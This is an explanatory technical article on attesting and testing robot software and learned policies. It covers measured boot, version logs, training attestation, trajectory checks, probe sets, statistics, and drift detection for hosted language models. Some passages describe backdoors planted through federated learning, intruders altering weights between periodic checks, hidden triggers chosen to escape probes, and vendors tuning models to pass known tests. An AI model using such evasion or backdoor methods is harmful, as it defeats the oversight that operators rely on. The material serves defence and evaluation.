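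A robot could check a server's attestation report before accepting movements from it. The version numbers that the 96-robot fleet received with every reply would then be better evidence of which version was running. On their own, they are only text produced by the server's software. If the server signed each reply with a key covered by its attestation report, the operator would know that measured software had produced the number. The approved values used to check the report would have to cover the weights as well as the program that loads them.

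Refusing to connect after a failed check is harmless when the only result is a missing paragraph of text. But a robot arm that loses its policy while holding a bottle needs a safe way to stop, so it makes sense to repeat the check between tasks.

Ordinary network equipment can also interfere with the proof. Many data centres put a machine in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic and distributes it, so the robot's encrypted connection ends at that machine instead of at the measured server. Spina and colleagues estimate that this affects most real deployments. They suggest using equipment that forwards the traffic without decrypting it, or adding a second layer of encryption that extends to the server.

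### When the approved values keep changing

Measured boot suits software that stays the same between updates. TianoCore's rules exclude from the registers any data that changes from one start to the next, such as the clock or the fan speed. The weights of a robot that keeps learning can also change between starts, so they are a poor fit for the registers.

In AgiBot's fleet, a new version could appear about every five minutes. If the verifier's list is an hour old, every healthy robot fails the check. After a week of false alarms, the staff will probably ignore a real one. The Trusted Computing Group describes the same danger for data centres, where a wrong result can lead staff to reject expensive hardware. It wants nearly every failure to indicate a real problem.

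The register is also harder to check when robots load new weights without restarting. Suppose version 117 has the measurement 16, as in the table, and version 118 has 29. An arm that started with version 117 and then loaded 118 has a register value of 67, while an arm that restarted and loaded 118 directly has 47. Both run the same software, but the verifier can't compare them with a single approved value. It has to repeat the calculation from each robot's event log and then check the last version in the log.

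#### Separating what learns from what doesn't

Engineers have faced a milder form of this problem. *Measured Boot*, the documentation for another open-source startup program called coreboot, describes how the program puts data that changes while the machine is in use into a separate register. The other registers therefore keep values that anyone can calculate in advance.

A robot could use one register for the code, the normalization statistics, the safety software and the frozen part of the policy, and another for the part that learns. In AgiBot's system, the first register would cover about nine tenths of the weights. Nothing it covers should change without an update, so any mismatch there would deserve attention.

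The learning part can't simply be exempt, however, because it produces the movements. If a robot proves only its fixed part, an intruder could still have replaced the action expert.

#### A log of every published version

The training server can sign each new version of the learning part and add its hash to an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or delete an entry without detection. A verifier then accepts a robot if its version is in the log. Fifty hashes an afternoon take up almost no space, and the log doesn't reveal the weights.

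The log also keeps faulty versions, so the verifier needs a rule about how old a version can be. A healthy robot may well be a version or two behind while it finishes an attempt. Accepting the latest three versions would allow for that and still reject last month's version.

Cohere records the approved values for its cloud models in a public log. According to Trusted Computing Group, such a log can't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, but it prevents a company from installing a malicious version and hiding it afterwards. A similar log for robot software would stop a manufacturer, or an intruder at the manufacturer, from sending one warehouse a version that no other customer could know about. But if the intruder controls the training server, the bad version is signed and logged like any other. The log entry then helps investigators later but doesn't protect the robots at the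 time.

### Attesting the training

The remaining option is to collect evidence of how each version was produced. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a system called Sentinel that does this, described in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. A compromised device can send changes that spoil the model or plant a hidden reaction to a particular input.

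Servers usually look for such changes by their statistics. This works badly when the devices have different data, because an honest device with unusual data also produces unusual changes. A robot that handles only glass bottles would look suspicious among robots that handle boxes. Sentinel checks how the device produced its changes instead:

1. The owner of the training program adds instructions to it that report each important step and each use of important values.
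2. At the start of a round, the server sends every device the current weights and a fresh random number.
3. While the device trains, a recorder in a protected part of its processor notes the order of the steps. It also checks that the training data and settings stay unchanged, and that the weights change only through the proper training step.
4. The protected part signs a hash of these records, the resulting changes and the random number.
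5. The server checks the signature and the records, and averages only the changes that pass.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 devices training on two standard collections of small images over 30 rounds. Some attacks redirected the training program to malicious code, and others replaced the values it used. For attacks meant to make the model misread images with a hidden mark, Sentinel reduced the success rate to 0% in all eight comparisons, compared with 8.4% to 70.5% under plain averaging and 0.1% to 49.5% under the best statistical filter.

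The results are less clear for attacks that aimed only to make the model worse. Sentinel had the highest accuracy in five of the eight comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they claim it was the most accurate. In one of the other three, it reached 67.2% and a simple filter reached 68.5%.

They measured the costs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer:

| Cost | Measured range |
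|---|---|
| Extra training time | 8.7% to 20.0% |
| Extra memory | 0.1% to 0.9% |
| Size of the records for one report | 2 to 119 kilobytes |
| Time to check one report | 1.9 to 6.3 milliseconds |

#### What carries over to robots

Sentinel fits best where robots train on board and share the results. The checking time would hardly matter, since a server could check 96 reports, one after another, in well under a second. The training time is less certain because the tests used small networks on an ordinary processor, with at most 256 examples at a time, and the recorder followed the program step by step. Training even a small part of a VLA would normally use a graphics processor, which the recorder did not have to follow in these tests.

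Central computers train the policies for AgiBot's fleet, so the evidence has to come from them. The central training program could run on an attested server and sign a statement such as "training code 2.3, parent 117, snapshots 5,210 to 5,236, result 118". The verifier could then require this statement as well as the log entry. An intruder with access to the log but not to the measured training program could no longer publish their own policy.

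Zhang and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy and that the devices may not be. A warehouse that rents robots is instead mainly unsure whether it can trust the manufacturer's server. Signed statements about central training would help only if the warehouse, or somebody acting for it, could check them.

Sentinel would not stop an intruder who interferes with a robot's camera, because Zhang and colleagues leave physical attacks largely outside their design. A correct training program can also learn something harmful from bad recordings.

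### After loading

Every step in the chain so far applies when a program or file is loaded into memory. An intruder can still take control of a robot after it has started correctly, without changing any file on its disk.

*OAT* (2018) illustrates this with a robotic arm that receives commands from a remote controller. An attacker tampers with a sensor so that it sends the arm input that exploits a bug in the arm's program. The arm no longer does what the controller commanded but still reports success, so the controller starts the next operation on other arms, which can cause more damage. A report of the files that the arm loaded would be correct but would not reveal the attack.

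One response is to keep measuring, and Spina and colleagues recommend doing so every 60 seconds by default. At each check, the machine measures parts of the operating system's core that should never change and looks for unexpected programs and network connections. If it stops reporting for two intervals, it automatically fails the check, so an intruder can't avoid detection by stopping the reports.

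With checks sixty seconds apart, however, a policy that produces a new chunk of movements every half second produces 120 chunks between checks. An intruder could also alter the weights in memory for twenty seconds and restore them before the next check. More frequent checks take up processor time that the robot needs for its own work. Spina and colleagues therefore advise running them when time-critical control doesn't need the processor, and see no benefit in checking more often than the control cycle repeats.

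These checks also miss much of what matters in a learning robot. They examine the operating system, but the weights in use are in the graphics processor's memory. Observing behaviour there depends on what each manufacturer's processor can report, and no standard exists yet. Many AI programs are written in languages such as Python, which can load more code while running, and the usual measurements may miss that code.

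The protected part of the processor can also have flaws. In *PDRIMA*, Mao and Chang (2025) argue that most defences for ARM TrustZone, the technology Sentinel uses, stop at secure boot or monitor only the ordinary software. They propose measuring the protected software repeatedly while it runs.

Other researchers try to record what a program actually does, step by step. This is demanding for robots because a fast control loop generates an enormous number of steps. In *ARTO*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) work on making such records efficient enough for machines that must react in real time.

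### Attesting the movement

Even a complete record of a program's steps may not show whether the arm moved correctly. If an intruder changes a speed or a target position, the program can run the same steps while the arm carries the box to the wrong place.

*TAT* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August, describes a system that attests the motion of an industrial arm. The arm has trajectory integrity if its motion conforms to its intended path. The system represents a task as a graph of timed motion events, then combines records of those events with joint measurements to verify the movement that took place.

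A simple invented task shows why it is useful to record both the times of events and the joint positions. An arm should start above a conveyor, reach a box after two seconds, close the gripper and arrive at the tray three seconds later. If someone halves the speed, the events still happen in the right order but at the wrong times. Moving the target by ten centimetres changes the joint positions, though the order and perhaps the times stay the same.

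Yao and colleagues built a prototype with hardware and software parts on an open-source arm and tested it on real task programs. It added at most 2.30% to memory use and 0.14% to running time. They report that the system still attested the trajectory effectively when they changed various parameters that affect motion. The short delay matters because a check that slows a robot's control loop can disturb its movement.

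TAT needs an intended path. An arm that repeats a programmed movement has one, but a VLA produces a new path for every box, depending on where the box lies. A version for learning robots would have to compare the motion with the chunk the policy had just produced. If the check used the approved statistics to convert the chunk, it could reveal a swapped statistics file, because the arm would go to 45° when the converted chunk specified 20°. It would not reveal altered weights, because the arm would carry out whatever the altered policy produced. Attesting a learning robot's motion can therefore supplement measuring its weights, but not replace it.

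The joint measurements need protection too, because attackers can alter or replay an arm's reported positions to hide its real path (*ViSTR-GP*, 2025). *ViSTR-GP* compares the reported positions with pictures from an overhead camera, and *WaveVerif* (2025) checks a robot's movements by their sound. Both methods use evidence that doesn't pass through the robot's own computer, so an intruder who controls only that computer can't falsify it.

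### Who decides what counts as approved

Birkholz and colleagues write that attestation can show a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'". In practice, good means that the measurements match a list. A robot running version 118 passes every time if that version's hash is on the list, even if the robot crushes one bottle in ten. A robot also passes if approved training has made it worse at handling bottles, or if its gripper has worn smooth. Spina and colleagues leave detecting changes in a model's output to separate monitoring tools, and plan to define a format for the results in a later version of their work.

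The list of hashes usually comes from the manufacturer. If an intruder gets into the computers that build the software, the list may contain the hash of the malicious version. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only if it is tied to something real, such as an audit of the software or its publication for anyone to inspect. One audit could serve all of a manufacturer's customers, but auditing billions of weights is harder than auditing code.

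Operators can set some of the approved values themselves. In Spina and colleagues' scheme, the platform supplier sets values for the operating system that customers can't override, and customers set the values for their own applications. The approvals in the invented warehouse arm's manifest follow a similar split.

For everything else, an operator can save the signed measurements when the robot passes its acceptance tests. A later report with the same measurements shows that the robot has loaded the software the operator tested, whatever the manufacturer's list contains. This method requires access to the signed reports and the event log, and a new round of tests after every update. It suits a frozen policy much better than one that changes during the shift.

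Robots for sale today may not offer any of this. In *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck reviewed 110 publications from 2020 to 2025 and found that adoption remained limited even in company networks that grant access based on each device's condition, where attestation has an obvious use.

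## Comparing behaviour before and after a suspected change

An attestation report can show that an arm has loaded version 118 instead of version 117, but not whether the arm now grips bottles differently. To find that out, someone has to compare how the two versions behave. In a replay test, a technician runs both versions on the same stored recordings and compares the resulting movements, as a manufacturer can before a release. In a physical test, the robot repeats standard tasks with each version, and someone counts the successes.

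Both tests need a probe set, a fixed collection of recorded inputs or standard physical tasks that the operator runs repeatedly to check for changes in behaviour. They also need the old version's files, ideally, or at least its results on the same probes from before the change. An operator who starts collecting only after the arm starts dropping boxes has nothing to compare the new behaviour with.

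### Replaying recorded inputs

Suppose a warehouse saved 2,000 moments from an arm's work in May, each with the camera images, the joint positions and the full instruction. In June, a technician runs them through the May version of the policy and the current one. A worn gripper, a moved lamp or heavier boxes can't affect the result, because both versions receive only the recordings. If the two versions produce the same movements but the arm now drops more boxes, the policy is probably not the cause, unless the June work includes situations that the recordings lack.

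The test should cover as much of the software as possible. Recordings of images straight from the camera will reveal an update that mixed up the colour channels, but recordings of images the software had already prepared won't. The technician should compare joint positions in degrees, after the software has converted the network's output, because the raw output wouldn't reveal a wrong statistics file. If the policy uses a memory or a summary of recent motion, the technician should play whole recordings in order, with the same starting memory each time.

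A difference between the two versions' movements doesn't show which version is better. Research on a related question, whether policies that stay closer to recorded human movements succeed more often, has had mixed results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of six saved policies for a Google robot, in which the correlation between accuracy on recordings and real success averaged 0.308, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Results from a simulation with realistic images had a correlation of 0.924 with real success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes a policy whose error on recordings rose during training while its success in simulation improved. By contrast, *The Great March 100* (2026) found that policies with smaller errors succeeded more often on one real robot. *WorldToken* (2026) found the same general pattern, with exceptions, across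 50 policies in simulation.

*WorldToken* gives two main causes for the exceptions. A recorded movement may be only one of several good ones, so a policy that passes a bottle on the left instead of the right gets a large error for a harmless choice. A small error can also change every later image and contact when the robot runs, while the recorded images stay the same.

Replay is therefore good for detecting that a policy has changed, but poor for judging whether the change did any harm. It is more informative when the technician looks separately at the moments that decide the outcome. For example, a difference of five millimetres matters more as the gripper closes on a bottle than on the way back to the conveyor. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* cites research which found that measuring the error only in those decisive parts of a task improves its correlation with real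 success.

### Why an unchanged policy can disagree with itself

Before blaming a difference on the new version, the technician needs to know how much the old version differs from itself. Random sampling is usually the largest source. *vla.cpp* (2026), which presents software for running VLAs, gives the calculation that many of them use. The policy starts with random numbers in place of a chunk of movements and improves them in several steps:

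new chunk = old chunk + step size × *v*.

Here *v* is the network's estimate of which way the numbers should move, given the images and the instruction. Depending on the starting numbers, the robot may grasp a cup by the rim or by the handle.

Numerical differences can remain even if the random numbers are the same. A computer that keeps four significant digits calculates 1,000 + 0.4 as 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. Real processors keep more digits, but a network performs billions of additions, and their order can depend on the hardware. On a shared server, the order can also depend on how many requests the processor handles together, a cause of variation that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Language models can therefore give different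 answers to the same question even with settings meant to prevent this, as *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out.

Timing matters only when the robot is moving. An arm that travels at half a metre per second covers one centimetre in 20 milliseconds. If the computer is briefly busy and takes the next picture that late, the policy receives a different image and may produce a different movement. A replay test removes this source of variation because it uses fixed images, so it can also miss a fault caused by slow computing.

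Chance alone can change a robot's measured success rate considerably. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang et al., 2026) reports ten tests of the same version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on one simulated task, with the same scenes each time and only the policy's random numbers changing. With 50 attempts per test, the success rate ranged from 12% to 28%. With 500 attempts, it still ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%. An operator who happened to measure 28% before an update and 12% after it could wrongly conclude that the update had made the robot much worse.

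Moving to another computer can add more variation. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published policy with its official files and random seeds. The scores on three simulated tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%. Small differences in the simulator's lighting and shadows may have contributed.

#### Setting the threshold

Running the same version twice shows how much its output varies by chance. Suppose the technician runs the May version on all 2,000 recordings, repeats this with new random numbers, and finds that the gripper positions differ by 3 millimetres on average. If the May and June versions also differ by 3 millimetres, the test has found no change. To set a threshold, the technician can repeat the same-version comparison 100 times and take the value that only five of the results exceeded. An unchanged policy will then cause a false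 alarm about once in 20 tests.

Some recordings need more repeats than others because the policy's movements vary more when it receives the same input several times. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) defines a measure of this called execution variability. It will probably be low while an arm carries a box along a clear path, and high when two boxes are equally close and the arm could reach for either.

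The technician can also give both versions the same starting numbers. Unchanged software on the same computer should then produce almost identical movements, so even a tiny change is visible. But each set of starting numbers produces only one of the movements a policy could make. If an update has raised the share of grasps by the rim from 40% to 70%, the technician can detect this only by repeating the runs with different numbers.

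### Choosing the probe set

If the warehouse picks its probes at random from a normal week, most will show cardboard boxes on a tidy conveyor. If one job in 100 involves bottles, a set of 200 probes will include about two bottle jobs, too few to reveal any problem with them. Each group of tasks therefore needs its own probes as well as its own result.

| Group | Examples for a warehouse arm | How to test |
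|---|---|---|
| Everyday work | Common box sizes, normal light | Replay and physical tasks |
| Rarely used skills | Glass bottles, a torn parcel | Replay and physical tasks |
| Past failures | The seconds before earlier drops and jams | Mostly replay |
| Safety | A hand near the tray, a blocked path, an instruction to stop | Replay, then physical tasks at low speed with a dummy |

There is no accepted way yet to tell whether such a set of tests is complete. Chishti and colleagues wrote their test prompts by hand from failures they could anticipate. They point out that ordinary software testing has established ways to measure coverage, such as checking values at the edge of the permitted range, but that there are none for systems that take natural language. For a robot, testing the edges would mean trying the heaviest permitted box, the dimmest permitted light and the furthest reachable corner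 of the tray. This is a sensible start, though it doesn't guarantee that the set is complete.

The probes should stay fixed so that results from different months are comparable, but a fixed set gradually stops resembling the robot's work. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed language models, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. It also helps to keep some probes secret from the manufacturer, which could otherwise adjust a new version, deliberately or not, until that version passes the known probes and little else.

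#### The share of outcomes that differ

Abbas and colleagues also give a simple measure of change between two versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)].

Here *x* is a situation, and *g* is the outcome that a version produces in it. For an arm, the outcome might be success, a dropped object, a timeout or a stop by the safety controller. The operator estimates *D* as the fraction of probes on which the two versions produce different outcomes.

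*D* can reveal a change that the success rate hides. Suppose the old version fails on ten of 100 probes, all of them boxes, and the new version fails on ten others, all of them bottles. Both succeed 90% of the time, but *D*, the share of probes with different outcomes, is 20%. *D* doesn't show whether a change is good, so someone has to look at the 20 cases. It also doesn't capture changes in behaviour that leave the outcome the same. If both versions get the box into the tray but the new one drops it from twice the height, that difference doesn't add to *D*.

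Two attempts at the same task can end differently by chance. If a version succeeds in 95% of its attempts and the failures are random, the probability that two attempts end differently is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The operator should therefore compare *D* between versions with *D* between two runs of the same version.

### Repeating physical tasks

A physical test includes what replay leaves out, such as friction, timing and the way a bottle tilts in the gripper. To compare two policies fairly, the operator has to keep the rest of the setup the same. They can mark each object's position on the table with tape and replace damaged objects with new ones of the same type. The light or the gripper may change between days, so it is safer to test both versions on the same day, switching between them in random order. The robotics team described in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also keeps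 the person running the test from knowing which version is active.

The variety of objects matters as well as the number of attempts. A hundred attempts with one bottle show how well the arm handles that bottle. For a claim about bottles in general, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises counting the different objects instead of the attempts.

#### How much one success rate tells

The best phone-packing policy in the 96-robot study, *Learning from Fleet Experience*, succeeded in 118 of its 120 attempts, or 98.3%. A policy with a somewhat different true rate could easily have produced the same result. The study uses the Wilson interval to express this uncertainty:

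centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 118/120 and *n* = 120, the centre is 96.8% and the half-width is 2.7 points, so the interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%. (The simpler textbook formula gives an upper limit of 100.6%, which is impossible.) The result is therefore consistent with failure rates from about one in 17 attempts to one in 200.

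Tests with fewer trials give much less precise results. With ten trials, the uncertainty interval extends about 30 percentage points either side of a rate near 50%, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks. With 100 trials, it extends about 10 points.

#### How many trials a comparison needs

Comparing two versions takes more trials, because both success rates are uncertain. The number per version is

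*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates and *m* is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that an unchanged policy causes a false alarm in one test out of 20. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which means that the test detects a real fall of this size four times out of five.

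For a fall from 95% to 85%, *m* is 0.90 and the expression in square brackets is 0.832 + 0.352 = 1.184. Its square divided by 0.01 is about 140.2, which rounds up to 141 trials. For a fall to 90%, the expression is 0.730 + 0.312 = 1.042, and its square divided by 0.0025 is about 434.3, which rounds up to 435 trials.

| Fall in success rate | Trials per version | Time for both versions at two minutes per trial |
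|---|---|---|
| 95% to 75% | 49 | 3.3 hours |
| 95% to 85% | 141 | 9.4 hours |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 29 hours |
| 95% to 94% | 8,158 | 544 hours |

These figures are for a single task. Fifty trials per version would be a generous test in most warehouses, but it would detect a fall in success rate from 95% to 85% only about four times in ten. If the test finds no change, that is only weak evidence that a fall of that size hasn't happened.

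#### Getting more from each trial

Matched trials can reduce the work. Both versions attempt the same arrangements of objects, and the operator looks at the cases where only one succeeds. Yang and colleagues use McNemar's test to compare policies this way. Suppose that, out of 50 arrangements, both versions succeed in 40, both fail in one, only the old version succeeds in eight, and only the new version succeeds in one. If the versions were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would be 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹, or about 3.9%, so the new version is probably worse.

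*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points. The number depends on how often the two versions' outcomes differ, and 57 is consistent with a difference in about 30% of the pairs. If outcomes differed in half of the pairs, the test would need about 96. To detect a fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%, 77 pairs are enough if every difference is a new failure. If the outcomes of the two versions are unrelated, matching does not reduce the number of trials needed.

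With these formulas, stopping as soon as the result looks clear raises the risk of a false alarm, because every extra look at the data is another chance of one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that lets the operator check after each trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough, without adding to that risk. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test with a fixed number of trials. It also separated policies faster when the testers scored how far each attempt got instead of recording only success or failure. For example, if an arm used to reach the tray before dropping a bottle and now drops it at the conveyor, its behaviour has changed, but a record of only success or failure would count both attempts as failures.

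### How companies check remote language models

A company that uses a language model hosted on someone else's servers can't inspect the weights, so it needs another way to detect an unannounced update.

An operator can't rely on the provider's version labels to detect an important change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of the identifiers that OpenAI attached to its answers to show which configuration had produced them. They sent the same request repeatedly over two months, using six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, even names with a fixed date that customers treat as frozen versions. The identifiers changed too often to show a customer when something important had changed.

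Researchers therefore look for changes in the answers themselves.

#### Fingerprints from a fixed set of questions

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, published a system in March 2026 called Stability Monitor. It sends a fixed set of prompts to a model several times each, 800 short requests in all, and turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This collection is the model's fingerprint. For each prompt, the system compares an old fingerprint with a new one using the energy distance:

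2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers).

The subtraction removes the variation within each set of answers. If the model hasn't changed, the result should be close to zero.

A permutation test then shows whether the distance could be due to chance. Suppose the old version of a policy places the gripper at 10.0, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.5 centimetres in four runs, and the new version places it at 11.1, 11.2, 11.4 and 11.6. There are 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a distance this large, so the probability of getting one by chance is 2/70, or about 3%.

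#### Questions on which the model is undecided

B3IT, a method by Chauvin and colleagues, needs only 15 requests per check because its questions are carefully chosen. A language model scores every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how strictly it picks the word with the highest score. B3IT sets the temperature as low as possible and looks for border inputs, which are questions where two words are practically tied for the highest score.

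Suppose two words both score 5.00, so the model picks each about half the time. Retraining then raises one score to 5.01. At a temperature of 0.001, the higher-scoring word becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, which almost never appears again. If the scores were 5 and 3, as on an ordinary question, the same small change would have no visible effect. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that receive different answers. It found at least one border input on about three quarters of the 131 services that Chauvin and colleagues tried.

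#### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment. It then checks whether answers from the same source match each other more than they match answers from the other source.

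| Method | Requests per check | Controlled tests | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability Monitor | 800 | Caught four of five kinds of change at the next check and the fifth after 18 checks | One provider's service changed at nearly every check in a month, another's never did |
| B3IT | 15 | Score of 0.9 for telling changed from unchanged models | 8 of 53 services changed in 23 days |
| Model Equality Testing | 200 to 250 | Typically a 77.4% chance of catching a change | 11 of 31 services differed from the published model |

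The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the methods faced different changes. Stability Monitor took 18 checks to find a slight reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. It also detected the other changes in its controlled tests, which included a different model and a less precise copy of the weights, but there were too few tests to estimate how often it would fail. B3IT's score of 0.9 means that it rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one in 90% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At a similar cost, the best earlier method that uses only answers reached 61%. B3IT also found eight changes on live services, and a provider's public records confirmed one of them, in which an entirely different model had replaced the original.

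Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence than a matching hash. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on companies that resell access to well-known models, and cautioned that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

#### How small a change a test can detect

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) argues that every test for a change in behaviour should come with a statement of its precision, as a laboratory scale does. Kaplan gave two language models a set of questions about matters such as accepting shutdown, and had another model judge the answers.

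In an initial null test, each version answered every question twice. On one set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, the two rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the variation came from the models and little from the judge, so asking more questions would improve the test more than using a better judge.

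The smallest change that a test can reliably detect is 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of its random error. The factor of 2.8 is the rounded sum of 1.96 and 0.842 from the sample-size formula. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. For Kaplan, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer and up to 11 points in more variable models.

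When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. The same calculation works for a robot arm. If both versions succeed in 114 of 120 trials, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval extends about 4.6 percentage points in each direction. Any change is therefore probably no larger than about 4.6 percentage points.

Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan retrained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its score on one set of questions fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. With reasoning switched off, the score fell by 30 points.

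### What carries over to robots

The comparison of repeated outputs can be applied to replay almost unchanged. Movements are already lists of numbers, so the energy distance can compare joint positions without the conversion that text needs. The operator can test a policy in the cloud this way if the manufacturer lets them send recorded images to the server. They should then test the old version on several days, because a change of server hardware can also alter the outputs. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a language-model service whose provider had only moved it to other hardware after a breakdown.

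Gao and colleagues trained a language model further on computer code, and their test could detect the change in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles. Retraining a robot's policy on a new task may likewise alter the movements it produces when given old recordings, even if none of them shows the new task. This is less likely if the manufacturer has trained only a small correction network that stays off during other work.

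Border inputs have a plausible counterpart in robotics. When two boxes are equally close, an arm may reach for either, and a small change in the weights could make it always choose the left one. An operator could search thousands of recordings for the moments when the unchanged policy varies most, then retest the policy on them to detect small changes. But B3IT relies on a temperature setting close to zero, which makes a language model almost always pick its most likely token. Many VLAs generate actions from random numbers and have no equivalent setting, so an operator can't assume that B3IT's detection results hold for them.

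Kaplan's finding about settings suggests testing a robot in every mode the operator uses. A policy that works at half speed may fail at full speed, where there is less time to correct the same error. Kaplan also counts the six wordings of a question as one question because their answers are related. An operator should be similarly cautious about counting six attempts with the same bottle in the same place as six separate tests.

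Physical trials take much longer than tests of a language model. A language model can answer the 800 requests needed for a fingerprint in little time, and hourly checks with B3IT cost about $2 a year at one provider's prices. Eight hundred two-minute trials would occupy a robot arm for almost 27 hours. Language-model tests also don't measure how harmful a change is. They count any replaced word as a difference, whatever the words mean, whereas an arm can usually miss its target by a millimetre without harm but not by five centimetres. For robots, replay is the quick and sensitive test, and physical trials are best kept for tasks where replay has shown a change or where a failure would be serious.

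### Changes that show only rarely

Suppose an update makes an arm swing outwards in one situation out of 10,000, perhaps when a particular label faces the camera. The chance that *n* random trials all miss it is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which takes

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956,

or about 30,000 trials. At two minutes each, one arm would need 1,000 hours, or six weeks of work day and night. A test of 120 trials would have a 1.2% chance of showing the fault.

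Replaying recordings is much faster. At a tenth of a second per calculation, a computer could process 30,000 moments in 50 minutes. But the moments would have to come from 30,000 independent situations, and pictures taken half a second apart show nearly the same one. If the label never appears in the recordings, replaying them more often won't help.

Targeted probes can find a rare fault in a handful of trials if someone has thought of the situation that triggers it. An intruder who plants a hidden reaction will choose a trigger that nobody is likely to test. Random trials don't require anyone to think of the situation, but even after 30,000 of them there is a 5% chance that the arm has never swung outwards.

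## Watching for gradual change in daily service

An arm that does 100 tasks a day completes 30,000 in ten months, so ordinary work eventually supplies more trials than a test programme could. These trials are useful only if someone records each outcome. In daily service, no old version runs alongside the current one for comparison, so the operator needs another way to tell a slow decline from a bad week.

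### What to record

Each log entry needs the time, robot, software version and object type. Six kinds of signal are also worth adding.

| Signal | What to save | What a lasting shift may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image brightness, object types, wording of instructions | New packaging, a failing lamp, a moved camera |
| Chosen movements | Side of the grasp, path, planned speed | A changed policy, or a normal response to changed inputs |
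| Forces and timing | Motor current, grip force, seconds per task, computing time | Wear, heavier goods, a slow computer |
| Outcomes | Success, drop, damage, second try | The robot does its job worse, whatever the cause |
| Human interventions | Who stepped in, when and why | Worse behaviour, or staff with different habits |
| Safety stops | Which limit or sensor triggered the stop | Wider movements, more people nearby, a dirty sensor |

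The number of interventions depends on the staff as much as on the robot. A new supervisor may take over at the first wobble, which raises the count. Experienced staff may straighten each box before the arm reaches it, so the outcomes look fine while the arm gets worse. Logging a short reason for each intervention helps to tell these cases apart. Operators should count safety stops per hour of operation, because an arm that runs twice as long will meet about twice as many passers-by.

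It also helps to save both the movement the policy commanded and the movement the joints made. If an arm lags further behind its commands every month, the cause is more likely to be the joints or the load than the policy.

A robot's choice of movements can change well before its success rate does. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites research on language-model agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of outputs fell 6.5-fold. Similarly, an arm that used to grasp bottles from either side may start grasping them only from the left, and its success rate may not drop until a delivery arrives with the left side blocked.

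Different signals can also catch different problems within a single attempt. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one monitor for inconsistent movements and another for lack of progress in the task. Only the second would flag an arm that hovers steadily over a box without grasping it. Using both monitors allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than using either alone.

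### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

Inputs are the easiest signal to collect, since nobody has to judge whether a task went well. But they are a poor basis for an alarm, because they can change without harming performance. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a study of cloud AI services, calls this pseudo drift and warns that checking too often can produce a stream of needless alerts about it.

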